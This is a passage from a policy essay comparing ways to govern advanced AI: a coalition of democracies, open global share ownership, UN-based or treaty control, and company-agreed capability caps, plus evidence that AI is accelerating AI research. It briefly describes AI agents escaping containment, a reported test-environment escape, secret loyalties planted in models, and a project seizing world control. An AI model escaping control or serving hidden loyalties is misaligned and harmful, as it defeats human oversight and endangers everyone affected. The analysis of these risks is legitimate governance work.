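The plan therefore depends heavily on American democracy, and confidence in it is low. In the spring of 2026, Pew Research Center found that 30 percent of Americans were satisfied with how their democracy was working, while 44 percent of Japanese, 51 percent of Australians and 61 percent of South Koreans were satisfied with theirs. Pew's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) reports that across 36 countries, a median of 23 percent had confidence in President Trump's handling of world affairs, and fewer people than before called the United States a reliable partner.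 These surveys are weak evidence about the risk of a coup, because people can be dissatisfied with a democracy that is in no danger of collapse. But they suggest that an allied government would have trouble persuading its voters to accept an American majority.

### The argument from orders of magnitude

Even if nine governments are safer than one, Forethought argues against extending the coalition to the whole world, partly because the United States would never agree to a global democracy and partly because the gains from one may be small. The second claim depends on measuring gains by how many times the number of represented people is multiplied by ten. Going from a single ruler to 100 million represented people takes eight multiplications. Including the rest of humanity adds fewer than two more, or only about one if the coalition already represents several hundred million people.

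On this scale, the value of representing *n* people is the logarithm of *n*. The table shows this value for the actual populations, from one dictator to everybody, alongside a head count.

| Step | People who gain representation | Orders of magnitude gained | Share of the total gain on the logarithmic scale | Share of the total gain by head count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler to the United States | 343 million | 8.5 | 86% | 4% |
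| The United States to the nine founders | 420 million | 0.35 | 3.5% | 5% |
| The nine founders to all of humanity | 7.4 billion | 1.0 | 10% | 91% |

The middle row is awkward for Forethought's argument. On Forethought's own scale, adding America's eight partners achieves about a third as much as adding the rest of the world would. If adding the rest of the world is too small a step to bother with, so is forming the coalition. The case for the coalition then has to rest on its power to prevent a dictatorship, which depends more on the number of independent governments than on the number of people they represent.

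Forethought values variety of moral views because people with different views can compromise with one another, and because a varied group is more likely to include someone who thinks carefully about right and wrong. A logarithmic scale makes sense for this kind of variety because each person added to a group is less likely than the last to hold a view that nobody else has. If the *n*th person has a 1/*n* chance of bringing a new view, the first hundred people bring about five views and the next hundred add less than one.

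But this works only if people join in random order, and the citizens of nine rich, allied countries are far from a random sample. Hardly any of them grew up in a village in Bihar or under Islamic law. A thousand people chosen by lot from the whole world may well have more varied moral views than all 760 million citizens of the founding countries, even though the logarithmic scale ranks the thousand almost six orders of magnitude lower. So the last step in the table probably adds much more variety than the 10 percent shown.

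The harm of having no vote should be measured by counting the people who lack one, because a Lomaran without a vote loses the same thing whether the project excludes a thousand other people or seven billion. By that measure, the coalition leaves 91 percent of the problem unsolved. Forethought's argument shows at most that excluding outsiders does little damage to the quality of the project's moral thinking, which doesn't answer the outsiders' objection to having no say.

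Forethought also points out that most beings with moral status would have no vote under either system, because most are future people, animals or possibly digital minds. But giving seven billion living outsiders a vote is a small gain only relative to that enormous total. They could vote next year if they were allowed to, whereas animals and future people could not. The same reasoning would also make it unimportant whether Americans or Germans had a vote, which Forethought does not conclude.

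### What the survey of 24 countries found

Forethought still worries that a worldwide electorate might be friendlier to dictators. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31 percent.

The figures come from a survey Pew carried out in early 2023. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) reports a median of 31 percent across all 24 countries, with a range from 8 percent in Sweden to 85 percent in India. It does not include the 64 percent figure. The most likely explanation is that Forethought weighted each country by its population, whereas a median counts Sweden and India equally. India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, so it would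 contribute roughly 35 of the 64 points. Other populous countries also scored high, including Indonesia at 77 percent, Mexico at 71 and Brazil at 57, according to figures repeated by the Sri Lankan outlet Counterpoint.

Weighting by population is reasonable if the alternative to a coalition would give each person one vote. If it would give each state one vote, Pew's median would be the better guide, and that median equals Forethought's figure for the likely members. The United States, which would hold most of the votes in the coalition, scored 32 percent.

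The survey's measure also makes support for dictatorship look stronger than it is. Pew counted anyone who called rule by a strong leader or by the military a good way to govern, even if they also approved of other systems. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* reports that in the same survey, a median of 26 percent approved of a strong leader and 15 percent of military rule, but 77 percent approved of representative democracy. When Pew asked people to say in their own words how to improve their democracy, hardly anyone proposed replacing it, and the share reached 1 percent only in Greece, Israel and Spain.

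Respondents were also answering a question about their own country. An Indonesian who would like a strong president in Jakarta has no obvious reason to want an American or Chinese one ruling Indonesia. Forethought argues that coalition members would insist on checks because each would fear domination by the others, and Indonesians have the same fear. A better reason for caution is that a worldwide project would give votes to governments that are already authoritarian. Forethought is reluctant to give them votes, but Pew's survey provides no evidence on this issue because it didn't cover China or Russia.

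### Open global investment

Bostrom's plan avoids the question of which countries to admit, because anyone with money could join. As Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes it, the plan has five elements:

- One or more companies build AGI and encourage people, funds and governments across the world to buy their shares.
- Laws, treaties and practical measures make it hard for any government to seize the companies.
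- The companies adopt stricter internal governance than an ordinary large corporation.
- The host government sets the rules for responsible development, perhaps as a partner in the business.
- Countries add whatever international agreements they find desirable and feasible.

Bostrom considers it an advantage that much of the shareholder plan is already in place. Foreigners can buy shares in Alphabet or Microsoft today without a treaty. He presents the plan mainly as a better option than nationalisation, which would exclude everyone outside the United States.

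A foreign shareholder would get a portion of the profits and usually a vote. Bostrom suggests, for illustration, that some shares might carry one vote, others ten and others a thousand, with the most powerful class going to founders and other key parties. If the founders held 1 percent of the company in thousand-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely, but Anthropic's voting rules are closer to his illustration, because ordinary buyers cannot outvote the founders.

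Foreign governments would have other kinds of influence. They could regulate the company's products at home, or sue in American courts if it neglected a legal duty to benefit the public. As a last resort, they could seize any data centres it had on their territory. The company could also design its American data centres to stop working unless enough foreign governments kept sending an approval signal. But the American government could still block a product or restrict its sale abroad, so Lomara might own shares in a company that was forbidden to sell to Lomarans.

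Bostrom argues that property rights would protect foreigners better than a treaty would. In a later version of the paper, he recalls that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop. American courts also let a new law override an older treaty. By contrast, the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, including property owned by foreigners.

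Compensation, however, would not preserve shareholders' votes. If the United States nationalised an AGI company and paid every shareholder a fair price, a Kenyan pension fund would have its cash but no further say over the AI. Bostrom's own example of a broken treaty illustrates the problem. The United States seized the Black Hills in the 1870s after promising them to the Sioux, and in 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the tribe $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money ever since because they want the land. The US government has also frozen foreigners' assets in past crises, and a struggle over superintelligence would surely count as one.

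### Who owns the world's shares?

Shares are a very unequal way to distribute control, but Bostrom's plan is somewhat more equal than American nationalisation as measured by the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, compared with 0.96 for a government project in which every American has an equal stake and no foreigner has any.

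The same method gives 0.91 for a coalition of the nine founding countries if all their citizens have equal stakes, the same as for open global investment. If the United States has 52 votes and the other eight countries share 15, the figure rises to about 0.94. These comparisons leave out the influence Americans would have as citizens of the host country, where they would elect the government that regulates the company as well as being free to buy its shares. Including that influence would make the comparison less favourable to Bostrom's plan than his figures are. A comparison of profits might be more favourable, since other countries would tax their own shareholders' gains.

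Suppose an AGI company is worth $1 trillion and its ownership is as unequal as ownership of the world's shares generally. If it were divided equally, each person on Earth would own $122 of it. Instead, the richest 1 percent would own about half, or roughly $6,000 each. The poorest half of humanity could own at most 5 percent, or $12 each, because a Gini of 0.90 or higher rules out a larger share. That limit assumes that a handful of people own 90 percent of the company and everyone else has an equal share of the rest. The true figure must be far smaller, and most of the poorest half would own nothing.

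Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but says they would probably have even less over a privately held American company or a government project. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest, and let those people decide democratically how to vote. Lomara's government would need $2.4 billion, or $122 for each citizen, to buy a stake in proportion to its population. A middle-income country could afford that for one company, but a poor country would struggle to, especially if several companies were competing and each was worth more than $1 trillion. The country would also have to invest before anyone knew which company would succeed, because the shares would cost much more afterwards.

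### The objection that it rewards early investors

The sharpest criticism on LessWrong was that Bostrom's plan would legitimise enormous wealth, and extra influence over the future, for founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. Foreigners who buy shares later would be paying those same people for a smaller stake. The critic had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because they did not want to help start another company whose work might endanger humanity. By August 2025 Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion.

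Bostrom replied that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He suggested addressing the critic's concern through praise and blame instead. He added that his plan allows higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percent on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100 percent, which would amount to confiscation.

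The first reply fairly defends investors against their own government, but it is less convincing as an answer to outsiders, who never agreed to those rules and had no chance to buy at the early price. Higher taxes would help outsiders only indirectly because, as Bostrom notes elsewhere in the paper, a company's taxes go mainly to the country where it is incorporated. An American tax on trillionaires would reduce inequality among Americans, and Congress would decide whether any of the money went abroad. Another commenter proposed changing control itself by heavily diluting the existing owners' shares before opening the company to the world. Current owners would have good reason to resist this, and their support is one of the main advantages Bostrom claims for his plan.

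Another commenter worried that the people running a company could design its AI to favour themselves over the public and even over other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials abuse their positions too, and that under his plan either the company or the host government could veto a dangerous step, whereas a government project would have only one possible veto. A second veto makes it easier to stop a reckless project, which would benefit outsiders as much as anyone. But Lomarans would hold neither veto, and a veto cannot be used to make a company sell medicine to Lomara.

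Outsiders would have reason to disagree about which plan is better. A rich investor in Singapore could buy a vote under Bostrom's plan but would have none under Forethought's, where only countries vote. Lomara, with few savings and no chips, would probably do better under Forethought's plan, because it would receive its small share of the profits without buying it. It would keep that share only as long as the members considered it in good standing.

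## The case for control by all states together

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put every dangerous part of atomic technology, at home and abroad, under an authority working within the United Nations. Forethought rejects control of transformative AI by the whole world partly because it thinks the United States would never agree to it, but the 1946 offer came close to that kind of control. No leading power has made a more serious offer to share control of a dangerous technology with everyone, and most of the reasons it failed apply to AI too.

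### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the US representative, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Countries could run harmless activities, such as medical research, under licence from the authority, and its inspectors would look for secret nuclear work.

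The idea of international ownership came from an earlier American report, which Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal oversaw and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely shaped. They thought inspection alone would fail. If countries could run their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each plant was making fuel or bombs, and a plant could switch from one to the other overnight. If only an international authority could run them, any other enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

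Baruch added penalties for breaking the atomic agreement. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions and so could have blocked penalties against itself. Baruch therefore insisted that no country have a veto over these penalties. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, controls would come later, and the veto would stay. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its bomb project and let inspectors in while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with no good way to check on anyone else. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none,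 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

The United States and the Soviet Union might have failed to agree whatever order the steps came in. Most UN members in 1946 usually sided with Washington, so Stalin could expect to lose votes in any authority without a veto. He also had spies inside the American bomb project to help him build his own bomb. Truman's government tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks, and historians still argue about how much it wanted an agreement.

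The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which nearly every state eventually joined, was much less equal. It let the five countries that already had bombs keep them, and it requires inspections only of everybody else. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, which they have not achieved. The treaty's wide membership is encouraging for anyone who wants worldwide limits on AI, but the powerful states accepted it largely because they were exempt from its limits.

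### Why a power over everyone should answer to everyone

The democratic principle behind universal control is that people who have to live under a decision should have a say in it. This usually gives people little claim to a say in another country's decisions, since a French pension law, for example, hardly affects Kenyans. But a decision to build superintelligence affects everyone. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from a Canadian think tank, points out that a small number of people in a handful of companies are now making such decisions, including whether to build AI far beyond human ability.

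The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a similar argument to the Security Council on 24 November 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports him saying that most states had had little say in the AI that would shape their futures, and that the UN's founders understood that "power must answer to law". A day earlier he had said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a few companies and people. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wants deep reform of global institutions, but argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only place where the whole world has a seat.

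Legitimacy matters most when somebody has to forbid something. In Forethought's plan, nine governments would cut off AI-related trade with a country that trained a large model without permission. Their authority over Lomara would rest on their being stronger. If the same limit came from a body in which Lomara had a vote, and applied to the United States as well, Lomara would have helped to make it. Legitimacy also helps with enforcement, because a limit on dangerous AI fails if one capable country ignores it. Countries that helped set the limit have more reason to report a secret data centre, or to turn away a company looking for somewhere with no rules.

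Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that countries are more likely to make and keep promises to share AI's gains before those gains exist. The same should be true of sharing control, since a country that might lose the race has reason to insure itself. But the leading country already has a fair idea that it is ahead. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026) reports an estimate that the United States controls around three-quarters of the computing power behind leading AI, and that two countries together hold roughly 90 percent. This argument should therefore appeal more to China, and to almost everyone else, than to the United States, whose agreement matters most.

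### How much power each proposal would move

Proposals for states to control AI together range from a committee of experts to a world parliament or government. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes several of the more modest bodies, which have precedents in climate science, aviation and nuclear energy. Cass-Beggs and colleagues go further and would add a laboratory with the exclusive right to do the riskiest work.

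| Body | Who would decide | Who would enforce | What Lomara would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent experts, and only on what the evidence supports | Nobody | The same evidence as richer countries |
| Inspection agency | Member states, on standards and limits | Mostly national governments, acting on the agency's findings | Some protection from accidents and misuse |
| Joint laboratory with exclusive rights | A council of states, on what to build and release | Inspectors who search for rival projects, with penalties behind them | A part in controlling the AI, and protection if the monopoly holds |
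| World parliament | Members elected directly by voters | World courts and police, or states willing to obey | A vote for every adult Lomaran |

A panel on AI can be useful without any power. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives small countries an account of the science that they could not produce alone. It has published reports since 1990, but it cannot make any government cut its emissions.

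The agency's power would depend on how it enforced its findings. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* compares it with the International Atomic Energy Agency and with the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The atomic agency can report cheating to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto penalties. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. This pressure requires no military force, and no single country has a formal veto over the banks' response.

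An AI agency could work in the same way, by naming models that had failed inspection so that countries, even small ones, could refuse to buy them. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants countries to buy a foreign company's models only if they have the right to cut those models off in an emergency. Without an agency, few poor countries could judge when to use that right. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said in November that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But refusing to buy models works only while the controller needs customers.

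Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose sorting AI systems by risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, higher-risk AI would need a licence, and very high-risk AI could exist only inside an international joint laboratory. Nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed. A council would make the political decisions, an agency would watch for breaches, and a separate body would settle disputes. The laboratory's exclusive rights follow the logic of Acheson and Lilienthal, because an inspector who finds a very large training run elsewhere does not need to determine its purpose.

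Computing power is harder to control than uranium. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the amount of computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that needed 10^27 operations today would need about 10^24 in six years, a thousandth as many. The laboratory would have to keep lowering the limit, and so inspect ever smaller data centres, or accept that its monopoly would weaken. The authority proposed in 1946 would have had an easier job, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb did not fall that quickly.

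Cass-Beggs and colleagues would also let a core group of countries adopt the scheme first. That makes the scheme more achievable, but Lomara would be in much the same position as under a coalition of democracies until it joined.

A world parliament would do the most for outsiders, but it is the option least likely to exist soon. Unlike in a council of governments, Lomara's members could sit with a party rather than a country, so a Lomaran farmer might belong to a worldwide majority that wanted cheaper medicine, even though Lomara had a tiny share of the seats. The European Parliament works like this, but it began in the 1950s as an assembly of delegates from national parliaments and held its first direct elections only in 1979.

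### What each voting rule would give a person

A council of states would need a voting rule. The table compares three rules for Tuvalu (about 10,000 people), India (about 1.5 billion) and the United States (343 million). The investment row uses each country's share of the computing power behind leading AI as a stand-in for its investment. India's 1 percent is an assumption.

| Rule | Tuvalu's share of votes | India's share | US share | Votes per person, if an Indian has 1 |
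|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | Tuvaluan 150,000, American 4.4 |
| By population | 0.0001% | 18% | 4% | Tuvaluan 1, American 1 |
| By investment | 0% | 1% | 75% | Tuvaluan 0, American about 330 |

If votes were allotted by investment, these figures would let the United States pass any decision alone, even one that required two-thirds of the votes. The Intelsat model reduces this problem by capping the leader's share. Giving each state one vote has the opposite fault, since states with less than a tenth of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority. Lomara, with 20 million people, would have about twice the share of votes under that rule that it would have if votes were allotted by population.

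Voting by population gives people in larger countries more influence if each country casts its votes as a block. Lionel Penrose, a British scientist, worked out why in 1946. One person's chance of deciding a close national vote shrinks with the square root of the number of voters. In a country with 100 times as many voters, each has a tenth of the chance, but the country has 100 times the weight in the council, so each voter has ten times the influence. By this reasoning, an Indian would have about 390 times as much influence as a Tuvaluan, and one state, one vote would reverse that ratio.

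Penrose's solution was to give each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population. India would then have about twice as many votes as the United States and 390 times as many as Tuvalu, and everyone's influence would be roughly equal. His calculation assumes that people make up their minds independently and vote freely. People whose government holds no free elections would have no influence under any voting rule.

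The most serious difficulty for control by all states is that many governments would vote on behalf of people who cannot remove them. If votes were allocated by population, China's leaders would cast 17 percent of them. By one count, a little over 2 billion people live in electoral democracies, so the governments of all other countries would cast about three-quarters of the votes. If India counts as a democracy too, that share falls to about 57 percent, which is still a majority.

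The danger of sharing control with autocracies depends on what the governments vote on. An autocrat who helps run an inspection agency can slow it down or try to shield a friend from its findings, but can't easily use it to oppress Lomara. Helping to run the only laboratory building superintelligence would give the same autocrat a say in what the most powerful machine in the world does. Autocracies also fear one another, so they might agree to keep any single government from controlling the AI, but they have much less reason to agree that it should protect free speech. Sharing the power to stop dangerous projects with them therefore seems much safer than sharing the power to direct the AI.

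### What a Security Council veto would do

The Security Council is the only UN body that can give every member state orders on peace and security. A decision needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The United States and China could therefore each block any order on AI.

Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped and shut down Lomara's hospitals. Even if fourteen members of the council voted to make the United States switch off the company's data centres, the American vote alone would block the decision. The council could probably act only against weaker countries without a powerful ally. Lomara itself, for example, might well face sanctions if it trained a forbidden model.

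Removing the veto would require amending the UN Charter, and each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block an amendment. Countries could write a separate treaty without a veto, as Baruch proposed for atomic energy, but the United States and China could then refuse to join. A universal body can probably either include the leading AI powers or have the means to punish them, but it would take an unusual crisis to get both.

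The leading powers might still accept limits they could not veto if they feared each other's AI, or their own, more than they disliked inspectors. Each would gain a check on its rival and on dozens of smaller competitors. The United States and the Soviet Union could have made a similar bargain over nuclear weapons in 1946, and neither did. But a government that wins a race to superintelligence might lose control of what it has built, because a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, could act on its own. Leaders who believed this would have a stronger selfish reason to agree than Truman and Stalin had.

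### What exists at the end of 2026

No worldwide body has any power over the companies and governments that build the most advanced AI. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 without a vote, according to the record of its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). A draft from that July, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), restricted both to non-military AI, which left out military uses, the ones outsiders may have most reason to fear.

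The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from every UN region, who serve independently of governments and companies, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The central warning of its first report, the *Preliminary Report* launched on 1 July 2026, is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities. The panel also says that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. A body that can only supply evidence cannot solve this problem.

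The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, written with the Costa Rican science minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, reports that 170 countries took part. Guterres said that 111 of them had never before joined any discussion on AI. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora complain that the scientists and the diplomats work separately, with no formal way for the panel's evidence to reach the negotiations. They want one in place before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

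Norway and Finland have asked for stronger measures. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, asks companies for mandatory testing before release and asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution". That institution would set standards, make it possible to verify compliance and bring states together when AI crossed agreed thresholds of ability. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Kenya, South Africa, Germany and Singapore, signed at the launch, and 32 countries had signed by 20 November. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signers. Of the official initiatives of 2026, this call comes closest to proposing an inspection agency, but it does not commit its signers to building one.

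President Macron of France organised the Paris Call of 9 November, which also brought in companies. It commits developers to disclose known risks and to maintain ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They promise to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards, so a country with lax authorities could sign without changing much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

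Two weeks later, Macron told a summit in Barbados that 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders had now signed the call, and that agreeing to its principles should be a condition for market access. If the European Union wrote those principles into law, they would bind any company that wanted to sell there. But their force would come from European law, so Lomara would be relying on European officials to make rules that suited it.

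Guterres and Mottley hosted that summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres called on governments to develop a common framework within a year for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared approaches to testing and basic rules on transparency. Gill had explained beforehand that countries would use it to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military AI off the agenda. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. The summit also produced a call for investment in poorer countries' ability to use and test AI, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for this.

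None of these initiatives can compel a government or company to do anything. They could still lead to a treaty, since treaties usually start with declarations, and more than 30 countries now openly support exploring an institution that could verify compliance. But the states that have signed are mostly those that such an institution would protect and that have little to lose by it.

### Limits agreed among the companies

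A few companies could agree on limits much faster than 193 countries could. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies cap how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The cap could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

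Altman and Brockman suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight is equivalent, on average, to choosing the next word from eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

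A cap that the companies respected would protect Lomarans as well as Californians, and it might arrive years before any treaty. There is some evidence that OpenAI means what it says. It reports pausing training of its most capable models in September, at a real cost to its business, after an agent escaped from a test environment. But a company that pauses alone for a few weeks could decide differently when the stakes are higher, which is why Altman and Brockman want the rules to cover all of OpenAI's rivals. A contract among the companies could make the cap binding if competition law allowed it, but no such contract exists.

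Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but their proposal gives society no way to do so. Under an agreement among companies, a few executives would choose the limit and could later relax it, and the people of Lomara would learn of the change from the news. A universal agency could use the same thresholds and give Lomara's government a vote on changing them. Companies could also adopt a cap now and hand it over to a public body later, in which case outsiders would be wise to ask for a written date for the handover.

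### A world body with no outside

A UN panel or an agreement among companies could be too weak. A world authority strong enough to enforce its rules on the United States and China could be too powerful, because nobody would be left to resist it. Immanuel Kant wanted lasting peace between nations, but in 1795 he warned against merging them all under one power. He thought it would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. Such a despotism might not collapse if loyal AI systems ran its police and tax offices.

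People living under past dictatorships could often flee abroad or get help from foreign governments. East Germans could watch West German television and see that people elsewhere lived differently. Under a world tyranny, there would be no outside country to offer refuge, help or an example of a different way of life.

The extent of this danger depends on which body the world builds. A panel or an inspection agency would be of little use to a dictator because it would leave armies, courts and AI companies in national hands. A laboratory with exclusive rights to superintelligence would be much more useful, because if it succeeded, it would hold a decisive strategic advantage by design, and anyone who captured it would face no rival. The laboratory's director could also try to plant secret loyalties in its models, just as the head of a private company could.

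An international staff would make a plot harder to carry out. American, Chinese and Indian engineers who distrusted one another would have good reason to check each other's work, so plotters would need either great secrecy or accomplices from several countries. This is a better safeguard than any single national project could offer. It would weaken if AI did more of the work and the humans understood less of it, or if the member governments found that they could divide the world among themselves.

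The founders could also limit the body's powers. They could follow Baruch in allowing no veto over penalties for breaking an agreed limit, but require every region's consent before the body took on any new power. They could give it an expiry date. They could also create several laboratories on different continents, though this would bring back some of the competition a single laboratory was supposed to end.

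Such precautions matter more to Lomara than its 0.5 percent of the votes. An inspection agency would give Lomara no share of the AI's profits but would leave it free to buy from several suppliers or build modest systems of its own. A joint laboratory might give it both a vote and a share. But if Lomara's government later came to think the laboratory was treating its people badly, it could not turn to a competitor, because the treaty would have made competitors illegal.

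## Whether one group's control would last and how far it would reach

Countries could create an AI monopoly by signing a treaty that outlaws rival laboratories. A single project might gain the same monopoly without a treaty if it got so far ahead that it could stop everyone else.

### How an AGI project could become a world government

Forethought points out in its January 2026 note on world government that the builders of the first AGI have to decide whom it obeys. They could give it a written constitution, but somebody must settle unclear cases and approve changes, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. The board would then control the AGI and, through it, the later systems the AGI helped build.

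Next, an intelligence explosion turns AGI into superintelligence while other countries still have much weaker systems. The project might then automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise an army very quickly and claim the resources of space. If the rest of the world doesn't stop it before its lead becomes decisive, the project makes the decisions that matter for everyone. Nobody could force it to give power back, though it could choose to, perhaps by publishing the AI for anyone to run.

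Forethought, which describes the note as work in progress, says the outcome depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how much the project needs from other people. Foreign chip suppliers would have plenty of chances to set conditions if the project had to keep buying from them for five years, but almost none if it lasted three months and needed only the computers it already had.

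Somebody will have to give the AI its instructions. A model trained to refuse illegitimate orders might refuse the board's, but according to Forethought, the board can change the model's constitution. Forethought thinks a private company is the builder least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government would probably take it over first.

### Evidence that a lead could grow

Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, the model-testing organisation, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI helping with the research, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

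Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a wide range for the estimate, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

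Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping each researcher if overall progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power is growing no faster than before, better methods have to account for the whole speed-up, so researchers must be finding them perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (The figure is 3 if the two sources used to contribute equally.)

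Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two count equally, output rises with the square root of each, so tripling output on the same computers takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have tripled output, so training more engineers may not be enough for a country to catch up. If faster progress speeds up further progress, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

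Acceleration also makes a fixed delay more serious. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap between Chinese models and their competitors at up to nine months. If China reaches every milestone nine months after the United States and both countries progress at twice the old pace, the delay equals 18 months of progress at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, the same delay equals seven and a half years.

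The hardware gap is already much larger than nine months. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and from that how many chips were running. They estimated the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

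According to Epoch AI, the research group that published the satellite study, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100 equivalents. Horinger therefore had about the same capacity in November 2026 as the leading American site had 27 months earlier.

Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips, may not close its gap with Nvidia soon. These chips need a special kind of fast memory. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia will have about 100 times Huawei's total computing power in 2028 if Huawei relies on Chinese memory. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that export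 controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up.

### Evidence that rivals would stay close

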